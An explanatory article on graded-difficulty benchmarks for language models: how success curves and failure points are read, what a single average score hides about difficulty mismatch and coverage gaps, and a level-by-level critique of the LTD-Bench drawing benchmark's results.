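# How graded-difficulty benchmarks locate the point where language models begin to fail

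## What is a graded-difficulty benchmark?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an artificial intelligence system to measure what it can do. The system is often a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes text, including computer code, in reply to written requests. Each question or task is called an item and is scored separately. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a well-known example, the MATH dataset, which holds 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. One item asks how many different pairs of marbles a boy could pick from a set of six, made up of three identical yellow marbles, one red, one green and one blue. The answer is 7. A short program compares the model's final answer with the stored one and marks it right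 or wrong, a method called exact match. When an answer can be nearly right, as a drawing can, testers may instead give partial credit, with a higher score for a closer answer.

The aggregate score, which headlines usually report, is the average result over all items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). That score alone is not enough to make an informed guess about whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even if the problem is known to be easy. Every score also depends on the test setup: the prompt, the tools the model may use, the limit on how much text it may produce and the software around it.

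A graded-difficulty benchmark records how hard each item is meant to be. Its designer either sorts the items into ordered levels, sometimes called tiers, or generates them using a setting that makes them harder as it increases. Items in the same level are meant to be equally hard. Testers can then report results separately for each level or value of the setting and look for the point where a model begins to fail.

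Grading tests by difficulty helps clarify a long argument over whether language models can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which summarises work by Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature*, both camps were partly right, because some of the tests required only basic problem-solving while others required advanced logic, abstraction and deep knowledge of a field. This may not fully settle the argument, since the failures on hard tests still need explaining, but it shifts the question to what degree models can reason.

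An item's nominal difficulty is the label its designer gives it. Its measured difficulty is how often models fail on it, and the two can differ. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares models to students in a class, who find different questions hard. It adds that difficulty depends on what counts as success, since a task that a model fails with one attempt may be much easier with several.

### Three ways of grading items

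Hendrycks and colleagues gave each problem in the MATH dataset a difficulty level from 1 to 5, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for mathematics competitions. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. The levels describe difficulty for humans and are relative to each subject, so the easiest precalculus problems are level 1 even though they may well be harder than level 1 problems in prealgebra. In 2021, the language models they tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems overall, and at most 15% at the easiest level. The five levels are still in use, although these results are out of date.

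The levels of a benchmark can also differ in the kind of task they use. The Youtu-Agent Team's *LTD-Bench* (2025) tests spatial reasoning by having language models draw. A typical easy item is to draw the letter H in a three-by-three grid of zeros and ones. At the normal level the model writes code that draws a letter out of curves, and at the hard level it writes code that draws an object, such as a cat with pointed ears, long whiskers and round eyes. A fall in scores is harder to interpret when the task changes between levels. A model that manages the grid but fails on the curves may have trouble with shapes outside a grid, or it may just write poor drawing code.

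A third design keeps the task the same and changes its size. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The number of disks is the difficulty parameter, the setting that the designer raises to make items harder. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, five take 31 and ten take 1,023. A program can set the puzzle at any size and check every move of an answer.

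Many generated benchmarks, such as *ArgGYM* (2026), combine several such settings into numbered levels. *ArgGYM* tests defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands only until a counterargument defeats it, and uses software to generate the items and verify the answers. Success was lower at higher levels in 11 of its 12 tasks. But when the analysis controlled for the structure of each item's arguments, the level number had no detectable association with success in 11 of the 12 tasks. The level number seems to have predicted success because it tracked these structural features. The features vary together, so it is hard to tell which of them make the items difficult.

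### The success curve and the failure point

A success curve plots a model's success rate against difficulty. The invented figures below are for two models, A and B, which each attempt the Tower of Hanoi fifty times at every size from three to eight disks.

| Number of disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, success rate | 100% | 98% | 92% | 74% | 44% | 12% |
| Model B, success rate | 90% | 84% | 78% | 70% | 58% | 40% |

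Both models score 70% overall. Model A solves almost all the small puzzles, but its accuracy drops steeply as the puzzles get larger. Model B makes mistakes even on the smallest puzzles, and its accuracy declines slowly.

The failure point is the lowest difficulty at which a model's success rate drops below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 80%, model A fails at six disks and model B at five. At 50%, the order reverses, with A failing at seven disks and B at eight. At 95%, A fails at five disks and B at three, the smallest size in the test. At 10%, neither model has a failure point in the table, and the tester would have to try larger puzzles to find one. A statement such as "model A fails at seven disks" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the threshold.

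A success rate of 50 percent is a common threshold, and it comes from the psychology of testing. Zhou and colleagues use it when they place Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model from Meta, at 4.3 on a scale of how much knowledge of natural science an item demands. They explain that the model has an even chance of solving an item at that level, a better chance at level 3 and a worse one at level 5, so it can still fail items below 4.3.

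Real curves are seldom as smooth as invented ones, but many follow the same general trend. *PROBE* (2026) tests how well models write computer code at difficulty levels from 0 to 3, and measures the share of automatic checks that each model's programs pass. Depending on the model, this share was between 50% and 83% at level 0 and between 7% and 37% at level 3. Every model therefore fell below 50% at some point after level 0. If success had required 90%, every model would have failed at level 0, and the same data would not have shown a change from success to failure.

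### Two meanings of "capability threshold"

Writers on graded tests sometimes call the point where a model begins to struggle a capability threshold. *LTD-Bench*, for example, criticises traditional benchmarks for being unable to pinpoint such thresholds. In AI companies' safety policies, the same phrase means a level at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives this definition in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its comparison of twelve developers' policies.

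Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Without protective measures, models at these levels "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set the levels, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause a disaster, such as by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds of the same type. A model reaches one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

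Testers calculate a failure point from test results, and they can do so for a children's puzzle as readily as for computer hacking. A company sets a safety threshold before any test by deciding what would be dangerous. A model reaches that threshold by becoming more capable, and reaching it has consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and also presented tighter monitoring and security.

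Graded tests can still help a company judge how close a model is to a critical level of capability. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" that target specific dangerous scenarios, and it sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical level so that there is time to react. These thresholds may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and other information. Suppose a company has network break-in exercises at ten levels of difficulty, and the level at which the model's success rate falls to 50% rises from 3 to 5 to 8 over three generations. That rise is a useful warning, but it does not show that serious harm becomes possible at level 8. Someone who understands real attacks would have to make that case by arguing that the exercises resemble them.

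The success rate also matters here because an attacker may not need a reliable tool. A model that succeeds at a break-in 10% of the time has failed by a 50% standard, but it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>).

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Zhou and colleagues object that the levels in safety work "were never defined or scaled". The objection about definitions no longer fits well, since both companies now define their thresholds at some length. The objection about scaling is stronger, because the definitions describe what a model would enable someone to do and do not place the thresholds on a scale of item difficulty, where a tester could compare them directly with a success curve.

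### What graded results are for

Researchers can use a graded benchmark to see which kinds of error become more common as items get harder. In *PROBE*, the share of programs by one smaller model, qwen2.5:14b, that failed to compile (the computer could not translate them into a form it can run) was 0.13 at level 0 and 0.39 at level 3, so part of that model's decline came from writing invalid code. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used the five MATH levels in a similar way on small models, measuring how many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read. An accuracy score alone would have counted those replies as wrong mathematics. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), they made up between 3.3% and 8.1% of replies at levels 1 to 4 and 18.1% at level 5.

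Zhou and colleagues take diagnosis further by grading each item on 18 separate scales, including logical reasoning and several branches of knowledge. In their simplified example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict that the model fails the item and could attribute the failure to its shortfall on the second scale.

Graded benchmarks also help researchers track progress. Once models solve nearly all the easy items, researchers can compare them on the harder ones without building a new benchmark. For *MATH Level 5*, Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, ran only the 1,324 hardest of the 5,000 test problems because models had not yet mastered them and they were the most informative. For competition mathematics more broadly, Epoch AI used a ten-point scale from Art of Problem Solving that covers many contests,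 and a finer scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States olympiad team, that rates individual olympiad problems. With such ratings, researchers can describe progress by how hard a problem AI can now solve, which stays useful longer than a percentage score on a test that all models will soon pass. However, the ratings reflect difficulty for humans, which does not always match difficulty for models.

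Graded-difficulty benchmarks matter most in practice for deciding where people can rely on a model. Zhou and colleagues mention three applications: sending each task to the model best suited to it, defining an operating area where success is assured, and rejecting a task in advance when failure would have serious consequences. All three require predicting the result on the next item, so a user needs to know the model's success rate at that item's difficulty. Someone who needs 95% of solutions to be correct could give the imaginary model A puzzles of up to four disks, but should not give model B any.

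## What does a single average score hide?

The two models in the Tower of Hanoi table tied at 70% on a test with the same number of attempts at every size. Many benchmarks have different numbers of items at each difficulty level, and that mix also affects the average. Suppose two other invented models take a benchmark with 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard items.

| | Easy (50 items) | Medium (30 items) | Hard (20 items) | Average over items | Average over levels |
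|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 60% | 10% | 70% | 56.7% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 45% | 70% | 65% |

On a benchmark with 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard items, model A solves 50, 18 and 2, and model B solves 40, 21 and 9, so both score 70%. If each level counted for a third of the score, B would lead by 8.3 points. With 80 easy, 10 medium and 10 hard items and the same accuracy at each level, A would lead 87% to 75.5%. Only the weight on each level changes across the three cases, and a reader who sees just the final score cannot tell what the weights were.

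### A score is an average over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a general account of the problem. They place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and write a model's success curve as *s*(*z*), where *z* is the difficulty. If a benchmark has *n* items with difficulties *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>*n*</sub>, the model's score is

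*S* = [*s*(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *s*(*z*<sub>*n*</sub>)] / *n*

The average score combines a model's success rates at each difficulty level, weighted by the number of benchmark items at that level. Levels with no items therefore don't affect the score.

A single average score can hide two problems. The first is a measure mismatch, where the benchmark's spread of difficulty differs from the one the user cares about, which Sun and colleagues call the target distribution. The second is a coverage gap, a stretch of the difficulty scale with no items.

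The tasks in a coding benchmark could easily differ from the work a company needs done. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes how a benchmark full of compact fixes, each in one place in a simply organised project, would under-represent tasks that require a wider search or changes in several places. The overall solve rate would not show this, so a company with a large, tangled code base might choose a model for its skill at a kind of repair the company seldom needs.

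Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how far a mismatch can distort a comparison. Let *D*<sub>B</sub> be the difference between two models' scores on the benchmark, and *D*<sub>T</sub> the difference they would have if the items followed the target distribution. Then

|*D*<sub>B</sub> − *D*<sub>T</sub>| ≤ *L* × *W*

Here *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the difficulty scale. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along that scale to match the target's distribution of difficulty. A mismatch between the two distributions matters little if the lead is about the same at every difficulty or if the items would hardly have to move.

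To apply this to the opening example, we place easy items at 0, medium items at 0.5 and hard items at 1, and give each level equal weight in the target. B's lead over A is −20 points on easy items, +10 on medium and +35 on hard. It rises fastest between easy and medium, by 30 points over half the scale, so *L* is 0.6. Reaching equal weights means moving 16.7% of the total weight from the easy level, 3.3% to medium and 13.3% to hard, so *W* = 0.033 × 0.5 + 0.133 × 1 = 0.15. The distortion can therefore be at most 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9 points. The actual distortion is 8.3 points.

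Therefore, if one model leads another by more than *L* × *W* under the target distribution, the benchmark must also rank it higher. B's lead of 8.3 points is slightly too small to guarantee this, and the benchmark does not show it.

*L* is awkward to use in practice. Knowing how steeply the lead changes with difficulty requires both models' results broken down by difficulty, and a tester who has those can reweight them without any bound. *W* seems more useful because it depends only on the items and the target, so a tester can calculate it before comparing any new models.

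### Improvements that fall inside a gap

Developers also use benchmarks to follow a model's progress during training, where gaps matter more. Suppose training raises the success rate by some minimum amount across a stretch of width *w* on the scale, and let *G* be the width of the benchmark's largest gap. A tester runs every item many times before and after training, then applies a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

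Sun and colleagues prove that if *w* is smaller than *G*, no such test can guarantee more than a 5% chance of detecting the improvement, however often the tester repeats the benchmark. The improvement may lie entirely inside the gap, which leaves the success rate on every item unchanged. The test then reports an improvement only as often as it would by mistake if the model had not improved. If *w* is larger than *G*, the improved stretch must contain at least one item, and with enough repetitions the tester will almost certainly detect the gain on that item.

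The first half of the theorem describes a worst case, in which an improvement is confined to the gap. A real gain probably tapers off, slightly raising scores on neighbouring items. The second half offers limited reassurance because its proof uses a test that checks each item separately and picks out the largest gain. On a 30-item benchmark, a 30-point gain on one item raises the average by only one point, so someone who watches only the average could easily miss an improvement that is detectable under the theorem.

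### Twenty-five benchmarks

Sun and colleagues examined 25 benchmarks in seven fields, including mathematics, coding and medicine, to find out how common these faults are. They first needed a difficulty for every item. For 21 of the benchmarks, they had 12 models attempt every item up to 32 times each. These models had between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters and came from different levels of a public leaderboard. The other four benchmarks are agentic, meaning the model has to carry out a task in many steps, often with tools. For those, the researchers used existing results from 15 to 66 models.

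They converted these results into difficulties with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates item difficulty and model ability together. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest. They had no particular use in mind, so they aimed for an even spread.

On 10 of the 25 benchmarks, *W* was at least 0.10, so the items would have to move an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be evenly spread. On 8, the largest gap was at least 0.10. Selected results follow.

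| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch (*W*) | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |

HumanEval is the only benchmark that crosses both lines. Of the eight with large gaps, six have 50 items or fewer.

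The AIME results are striking because developers often use these two sets to monitor the training of reasoning models. About half of the scale between the easiest and the hardest problem lies in five empty stretches. Much of this comes from having so few problems. Thirty items placed at random would have a largest gap of about 0.14 on average, not far below the measured 0.179 and 0.158, and Sun and colleagues put the uncertainty of their largest-gap figures at between 0.017 and 0.041. They accept that small benchmarks will have larger gaps, but reply that such a gap is still a range of difficulty that the benchmark does not test. That seems right, but it means the problem with AIME is mainly its small size. Size does not explain the largest gap in ScienceQA, which is only 0.045 but about 19 times what random placement of that many items would give.

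Sun and colleagues tested how much mismatch changes rankings on eight mathematics benchmarks. They removed items from each benchmark until the rest were more evenly spread, then compared its ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. More than half of the total gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight did not improve at all. For most of these benchmarks, the uneven spread had little effect on the order of the models.

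### Filling the gaps

Sun and colleagues also propose BenchFill, a method that writes new items to fill gaps in difficulty. It takes four existing items with difficulties near the midpoint of a gap and has a language model rewrite each into four variants. A second language model checks the answers. The original test models then attempt the valid variants, and their results place each variant on the benchmark's difficulty scale. The variants closest to the midpoint are used to start the next round. The process runs for up to eight rounds, and human experts check the final selection.

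The changes can be small. In one item, the task is to find how many white rooks can share an 8×8 chessboard with 6 black ones if every rook may attack only rooks of the other colour. BenchFill enlarged the board to 9×9 and added a black rook, which raised the difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886, against a target of 0.885.

BenchFill added three items to each of eight benchmarks and reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by an average of 32.67%, close to the 35.06% that three perfectly placed items would have achieved. A baseline that made the same number of rewrites, but from randomly chosen items and without feedback between rounds, achieved a 17.52% reduction.

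To check whether narrower gaps help testers notice progress, Sun and colleagues gave three models a little extra training to improve them around one difficulty gap in AIME 2024, 2025 or 2026. On the original 30 problems, the average scores rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. With one BenchFill item added, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all statistically detectable. Adding an item from the baseline method made no such difference.

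Almost all of the extra gain came from the new item. To raise the 31-item average by that much, the model's success rate on the added item must have risen by about 72 points in the first case, 84 in the second and 100 in the third. This is good evidence that a large change can go undetected in a 30-item average, but weaker evidence of a general improvement at that level of difficulty. With only one item, we can't tell whether the model got better at all problems of that difficulty or only at that problem and its close relatives.

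### Is difficulty a single scale?

The whole argument relies on giving each item one number for difficulty and treating items with the same number as interchangeable, but real models often do better on some of those items than on others. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 1,348 models did on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. On questions about adjective order, the Phi model scored 92.0% and the DeepSeek model 56.0%. On geometric shapes, the Phi model scored 21.6% and the DeepSeek model 55.6%.

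An even odder pair of results comes from a task with yes-or-no answers. One model got all 122 "yes" items right and none of the 128 "no" items, and another did the reverse. Their scores, 48.8% and 51.2%, are almost the same. Sorting the items by difficulty might not explain this pattern, because the two groups have different correct answers but don't necessarily differ in how hard the reasoning is.

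Sun and colleagues use the simplest form of item response theory, which gives each model one ability and each item one difficulty. As Luo and colleagues point out, item response models of this kind assume that a more able model has a better chance on every item. If that were strictly true, two success curves could never cross, no reweighting could reverse a ranking, and models A and B from the opening example could not exist. The data of Sun and colleagues depart from this rule. When they compared pairs of models item by item, the model that was weaker overall did better in 4% of comparisons on AIME 2024 and in 26% on MedQA, a medical benchmark. A tester can still use the estimates only to put items in order, then measure each model's success directly at each difficulty. But the difficulties come from a formula that rules out the most worrying kind of distortion, a reversed ranking.

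Sun and colleagues tried versions with two and three dimensions of ability, but the estimates did not converge. Because they had so few models for most benchmarks, this is weak evidence on whether one dimension is enough. In a separate analysis of 100 models, Luo and colleagues found that letting models and items differ along two further dimensions improved the prediction of held-out answers in all ten trials.

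Scores across many benchmarks give more support to a single scale. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of a similar analysis explained about half of the variation. A weaker second component was associated with strength in agentic tasks and weakness in vision and mathematics, and mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from the others. A single number therefore seems to be a fair first approximation, but it leaves out enough variation to matter to someone who needs a particular skill.

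### Whose difficulty, and which target?

Estimated difficulty also depends on which models take the test. Zhou and colleagues raise this as a general objection to item response theory in AI evaluation, and designed their 18 scales to avoid it. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be, using its own method of estimating difficulty on 30 models and 35,550 questions. With only large models, 58% of the questions came out as "overly easy". With only small or only medium-sized models, more than 30% came out as impossible. With all sizes together, such extremes fell below 3%.

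Sun and colleagues chose a wide range of models for this reason. When they left out each of the 12 models in turn, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark. This suggests that no single model has much effect on the scale, but removing one model is a mild test. A pool made up entirely of newer, stronger models could still produce a different scale.

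Even with a fixed pool, the distances on the scale are partly conventional. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that in item response theory the size of each step comes from the shape of the curve the analyst assumes. A different curve could fit the data about as well but would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. A gap between two items would remain, but its width would change, and so would *W*. The thresholds of 0.10 are therefore partly arbitrary.

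Rescaling each benchmark separately also means that a tenth of the scale on ScienceQA is not the same amount of difficulty as a tenth on AIME. Neither measure covers anything beyond a benchmark's own hardest item, so a set of evenly graded school arithmetic problems could score very well on both and still be useless for testing a strong model.

The even target also needs a defence, and Sun and colleagues give one for the case where all anyone knows is one model's average lead across the whole scale, and the lead could be concentrated anywhere. Any uneven weighting might then put too little weight on the region where the lead lies, so only an even weighting is certain to show the full average lead. They do not claim that an even weighting is the best choice when more is known.

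*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in choosing the difficulty of, say, 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally difficult, the benchmark can separate models of nearly equal ability, but only near that level. Spreading out the difficulties makes the benchmark useful over a wider range, with noisier results at each point. A company that wants to know whether a model can handle one specific grade of task should therefore concentrate its questions around that grade, even if this leaves the difficulties far from evenly spread.

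### When an average is enough

An average over items is easy to calculate and check, and it needs no estimates of difficulty. It is also steadier than a score for one level because it uses more items. In the opening example, the average is based on 100 items and the score for the hard level on 20. Sometimes only average scores are available. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, uses them because many of those benchmarks have no results available for individual questions.

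Averages also get the order of models mostly right. Zhang and colleagues gave more credit for harder questions, and their ranking still agreed with plain accuracy on about 92% of pairs of models. Where the two disagree, the weighted ranking is not always better. It placed Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20.2% accuracy, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.5%, because Qwen2-0.5B solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of those correct answers may have been guesses. Different benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of 17 benchmarks was 0.73.

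An average score that can tell strong models from weak ones may not be good enough for choosing among the strong ones. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied 1,000 models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. About 78% of the questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Models' ability on STEM questions correlated at 0.965 with their ability on the rest, yet someone who picked the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 22% of the 50 that did best on STEM questions.

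The average is easiest to justify when the benchmark's mix of items matches the work the model will do. *W* is then zero, and the average is not distorted. If half of a company's tasks are easy, 30% are medium and 20% are hard, models A and B will each complete 70% of them.

The separate levels may still be useful to the company if it can recognise the hard tasks in advance and give them to its staff. Of the 80 tasks left in every 100, model A would complete 68 (85%) and model B 61 (76%).

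## How does a benchmark of grids, curves and objects work, and what did it find?

Separate results for each level are only as useful as the levels themselves. The drawing benchmark *LTD-Bench* (short for "Let Them Draw") is a good test of this, because its designers set out to find where models fail. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and at Xiamen University designed the benchmark and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Its three levels are Easy, Normal and Hard.

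The results are strong evidence that most of the models tested were poor at drawing and reading shapes through text. They are much weaker evidence of where each model begins to fail, because scores often rise from one difficulty level to the next.

### What the 183 items ask for

In a generation item, the model receives a description and has to draw it. Recognition items present a drawing as text, and the model has to identify the character shown.

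| Level | Generation | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 items: write a character as a grid of zeros and ones, such as K in 5 rows and 4 columns | 36 items: name the character in a grid |
| Normal | 36 items: write code that draws a character out of curves, such as a green letter Q | 36 items: name the character that a piece of code draws |
| Hard | 25 items: write code that draws an object, such as a round clock showing 9:30 | None |

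A good answer to the Easy generation item would be this matrix, in which each 1 is a filled cell:

```
1 0 0 1
1 0 1 0
1 1 0 0
1 0 1 0
1 0 0 1
```

The model processes the K as rows of characters, never as a picture. It writes the rows one after another and has to keep track of each 1's column to make the slanting strokes. In a recognition item, it receives rows like these and has to identify the letter.

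At the Normal level, the model picks coordinates for curves, without a grid, and writes a Python program that the testers run to produce an image. The instructions forbid functions that would print the letter as text. For recognition, the model reads a program and names the letter or digit that program would draw. For example, if the code draws a circle and then a short slanting line across its lower right edge, the answer is probably Q.

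The Hard level has only generation items, each specifying an object and some features it must have. In one, the model must generate a plane seen from above, with wings much longer than its tail. A model's Hard score therefore doesn't measure recognition, which makes up half of the cells at each of the other levels.

### How people and GPT-4.1 scored the answers

Recognition items have one right answer, so the testers scored them by exact match. Drawings are harder to mark because many different grids make an acceptable K. At the Easy and Normal levels, the drawings were judged by ten people per level, ranging from new undergraduates to laboratory engineers, and by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. A model's generation score at these levels is the average of the human and GPT-4.1 results.

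*LTD-Bench* doesn't report how often the ten annotators disagreed. Every human score corresponds to a whole number of drawings, such as 40 out of 50, which would be surprising if the annotators had often disagreed and the testers had simply averaged their verdicts. Probably either the annotators were nearly unanimous or a majority vote settled each drawing.

GPT-4.1 answered yes or no to whether a drawing showed the intended character. Its answers varied between runs even at the setting meant to make them most repeatable, so the testers ran it five times. At the Easy level it was given the matrix as text, without a rendered picture, so it was doing a version of the recognition task with the expected answer already in the question.

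At the Hard level, GPT-4.1 was the only judge, because the designers worried that human judges' tastes would affect their scores. It scored each drawing on a rubric with eleven steps from 0.0 to 1.0. A drawing that nobody could identify scores 0.0, one that is basically recognisable but doesn't meet the requirements scores 0.4, and one that basically meets them all scores 0.7. A score of 1.0 requires a perfectly identifiable object with extremely rich detail. A program that fails to run also scores 0.

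The overall score is the average of the five cells in the table above. Each cell counts for a fifth of the score regardless of how many items it holds, so one Hard drawing has twice the weight of one Easy drawing.

### Reading the results level by level

The seven models came from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes QwQ and Qwen), and two American ones, OpenAI and Meta. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. All figures are percentages.

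| Model | Easy generation | Easy recognition | Normal generation | Normal recognition | Hard generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 65.3 | 77.8 | 63.2 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 71.6 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.0 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 41.7 | 45.8 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.0 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 58.3 | 42.0 | 48.1 |
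| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.0 | 13.9 | 18.1 | 25.0 | 40.8 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.0 | 11.1 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 35.2 | 27.1 |

Generation scores fall from Easy to Normal for all seven models, by 14 to 38 points, as they are supposed to on a graded benchmark. The drop appears in the human scores and GPT-4.1's scores separately, so it doesn't depend on who did the marking.

Recognition scores, by contrast, rose at the Normal level for all seven models, though the gains varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 went from 13 correct answers out of 36 to 23, while GPT-4o went from 15 to 16.

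Generation scores rise from Normal to Hard for six of the seven models, even though the Hard tasks were supposed to be more difficult. Some of these rises are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4.1-mini's 0.8 points, but Qwen2.5's score more than doubles, from 18.1% to 40.8%. DeepSeek-R1's score falls by about two points.

Averaging the generation and recognition scores at each level would give DeepSeek-V3 54% at Easy, 59% at Normal and 66% at Hard, and GPT-4.1-mini 62%, 63% and 72%. Taken at face value, these averages would mean that both models get better as the tasks get harder. Only DeepSeek-R1 (76%, 72%, 63%) and QwQ-32B (51%, 49%, 42%) have averages that never rise from one level to the next harder one.

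### What changes along with the level

Several confounds in *LTD-Bench* help explain these reversals. A confound is something other than the intended difficulty that changes from level to level and affects the scores.

For recognition, the input changes from a matrix to code. Language models have been trained on enormous amounts of code, and a line of code can specify a circle and its position directly, whereas in a matrix the model has to line up digits from separate rows to find the same circle. That would explain why every model did better on the nominally harder items, though the designers did not test this explanation. The Normal prompt also specifies that the answer is a letter or number, while the Easy prompt mentions only "a certain character", which leaves more possibilities open.

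For generation, the output changes from a matrix to a program, so a failed Q may come from bad code or from a poor idea of the shape.

Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, tried to separate these two causes by testing eight openly available models that had no training on images. In one task, the prompt described the complete geometry in words, such as a red circle with a radius of 10 cells centred at row 12, column 12, and the model only had to turn it into code. About 98% of attempts passed. In another task, the model had to work out the arrangement itself, and performance differed widely between models. This suggests that the main difficulty was composing a shape rather than writing code. The evidence applies only partly to *LTD-Bench*, because these models drew on a 24-by-24 canvas with six simple commands, which is easier than drawing freely with Python.

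Nedungadi and colleagues also repeated the same requests, changing only the output format from their own commands to SVG, a common text format for graphics. All the models scored higher on the arrangement task. The researchers had avoided SVG in the main test because models have seen so much of it in training that they may reproduce remembered patterns. Changing the output format can therefore raise or lower a score even when the requested drawing is the same.

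The rise from Normal to Hard has a different cause. Hard drawings can earn partial credit, while Normal drawings only pass or fail. If all 25 of a model's Hard objects were basically recognisable but failed to meet the requirements, the rubric would give each one 0.4 and the model would score 40%, almost exactly what Qwen2.5 scored. If a drawing needed 0.7 to pass, the same model would score zero. *LTD-Bench* reports only the average at this level, and a 40% average could equally come from a few good drawings among many failures.

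The people who helped mark the Normal drawings are also missing from the Hard level. The next table separates their scores from GPT-4.1's.

| Model | Easy, people | Easy, GPT-4.1 | Normal, people | Normal, GPT-4.1 | Hard, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.0 | 88.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 47.2 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
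| GPT-4o | 76.0 | 86.0 | 36.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 58.0 | 72.0 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.0 | 70.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.0 | 60.0 | 16.7 | 30.6 | 35.2 |

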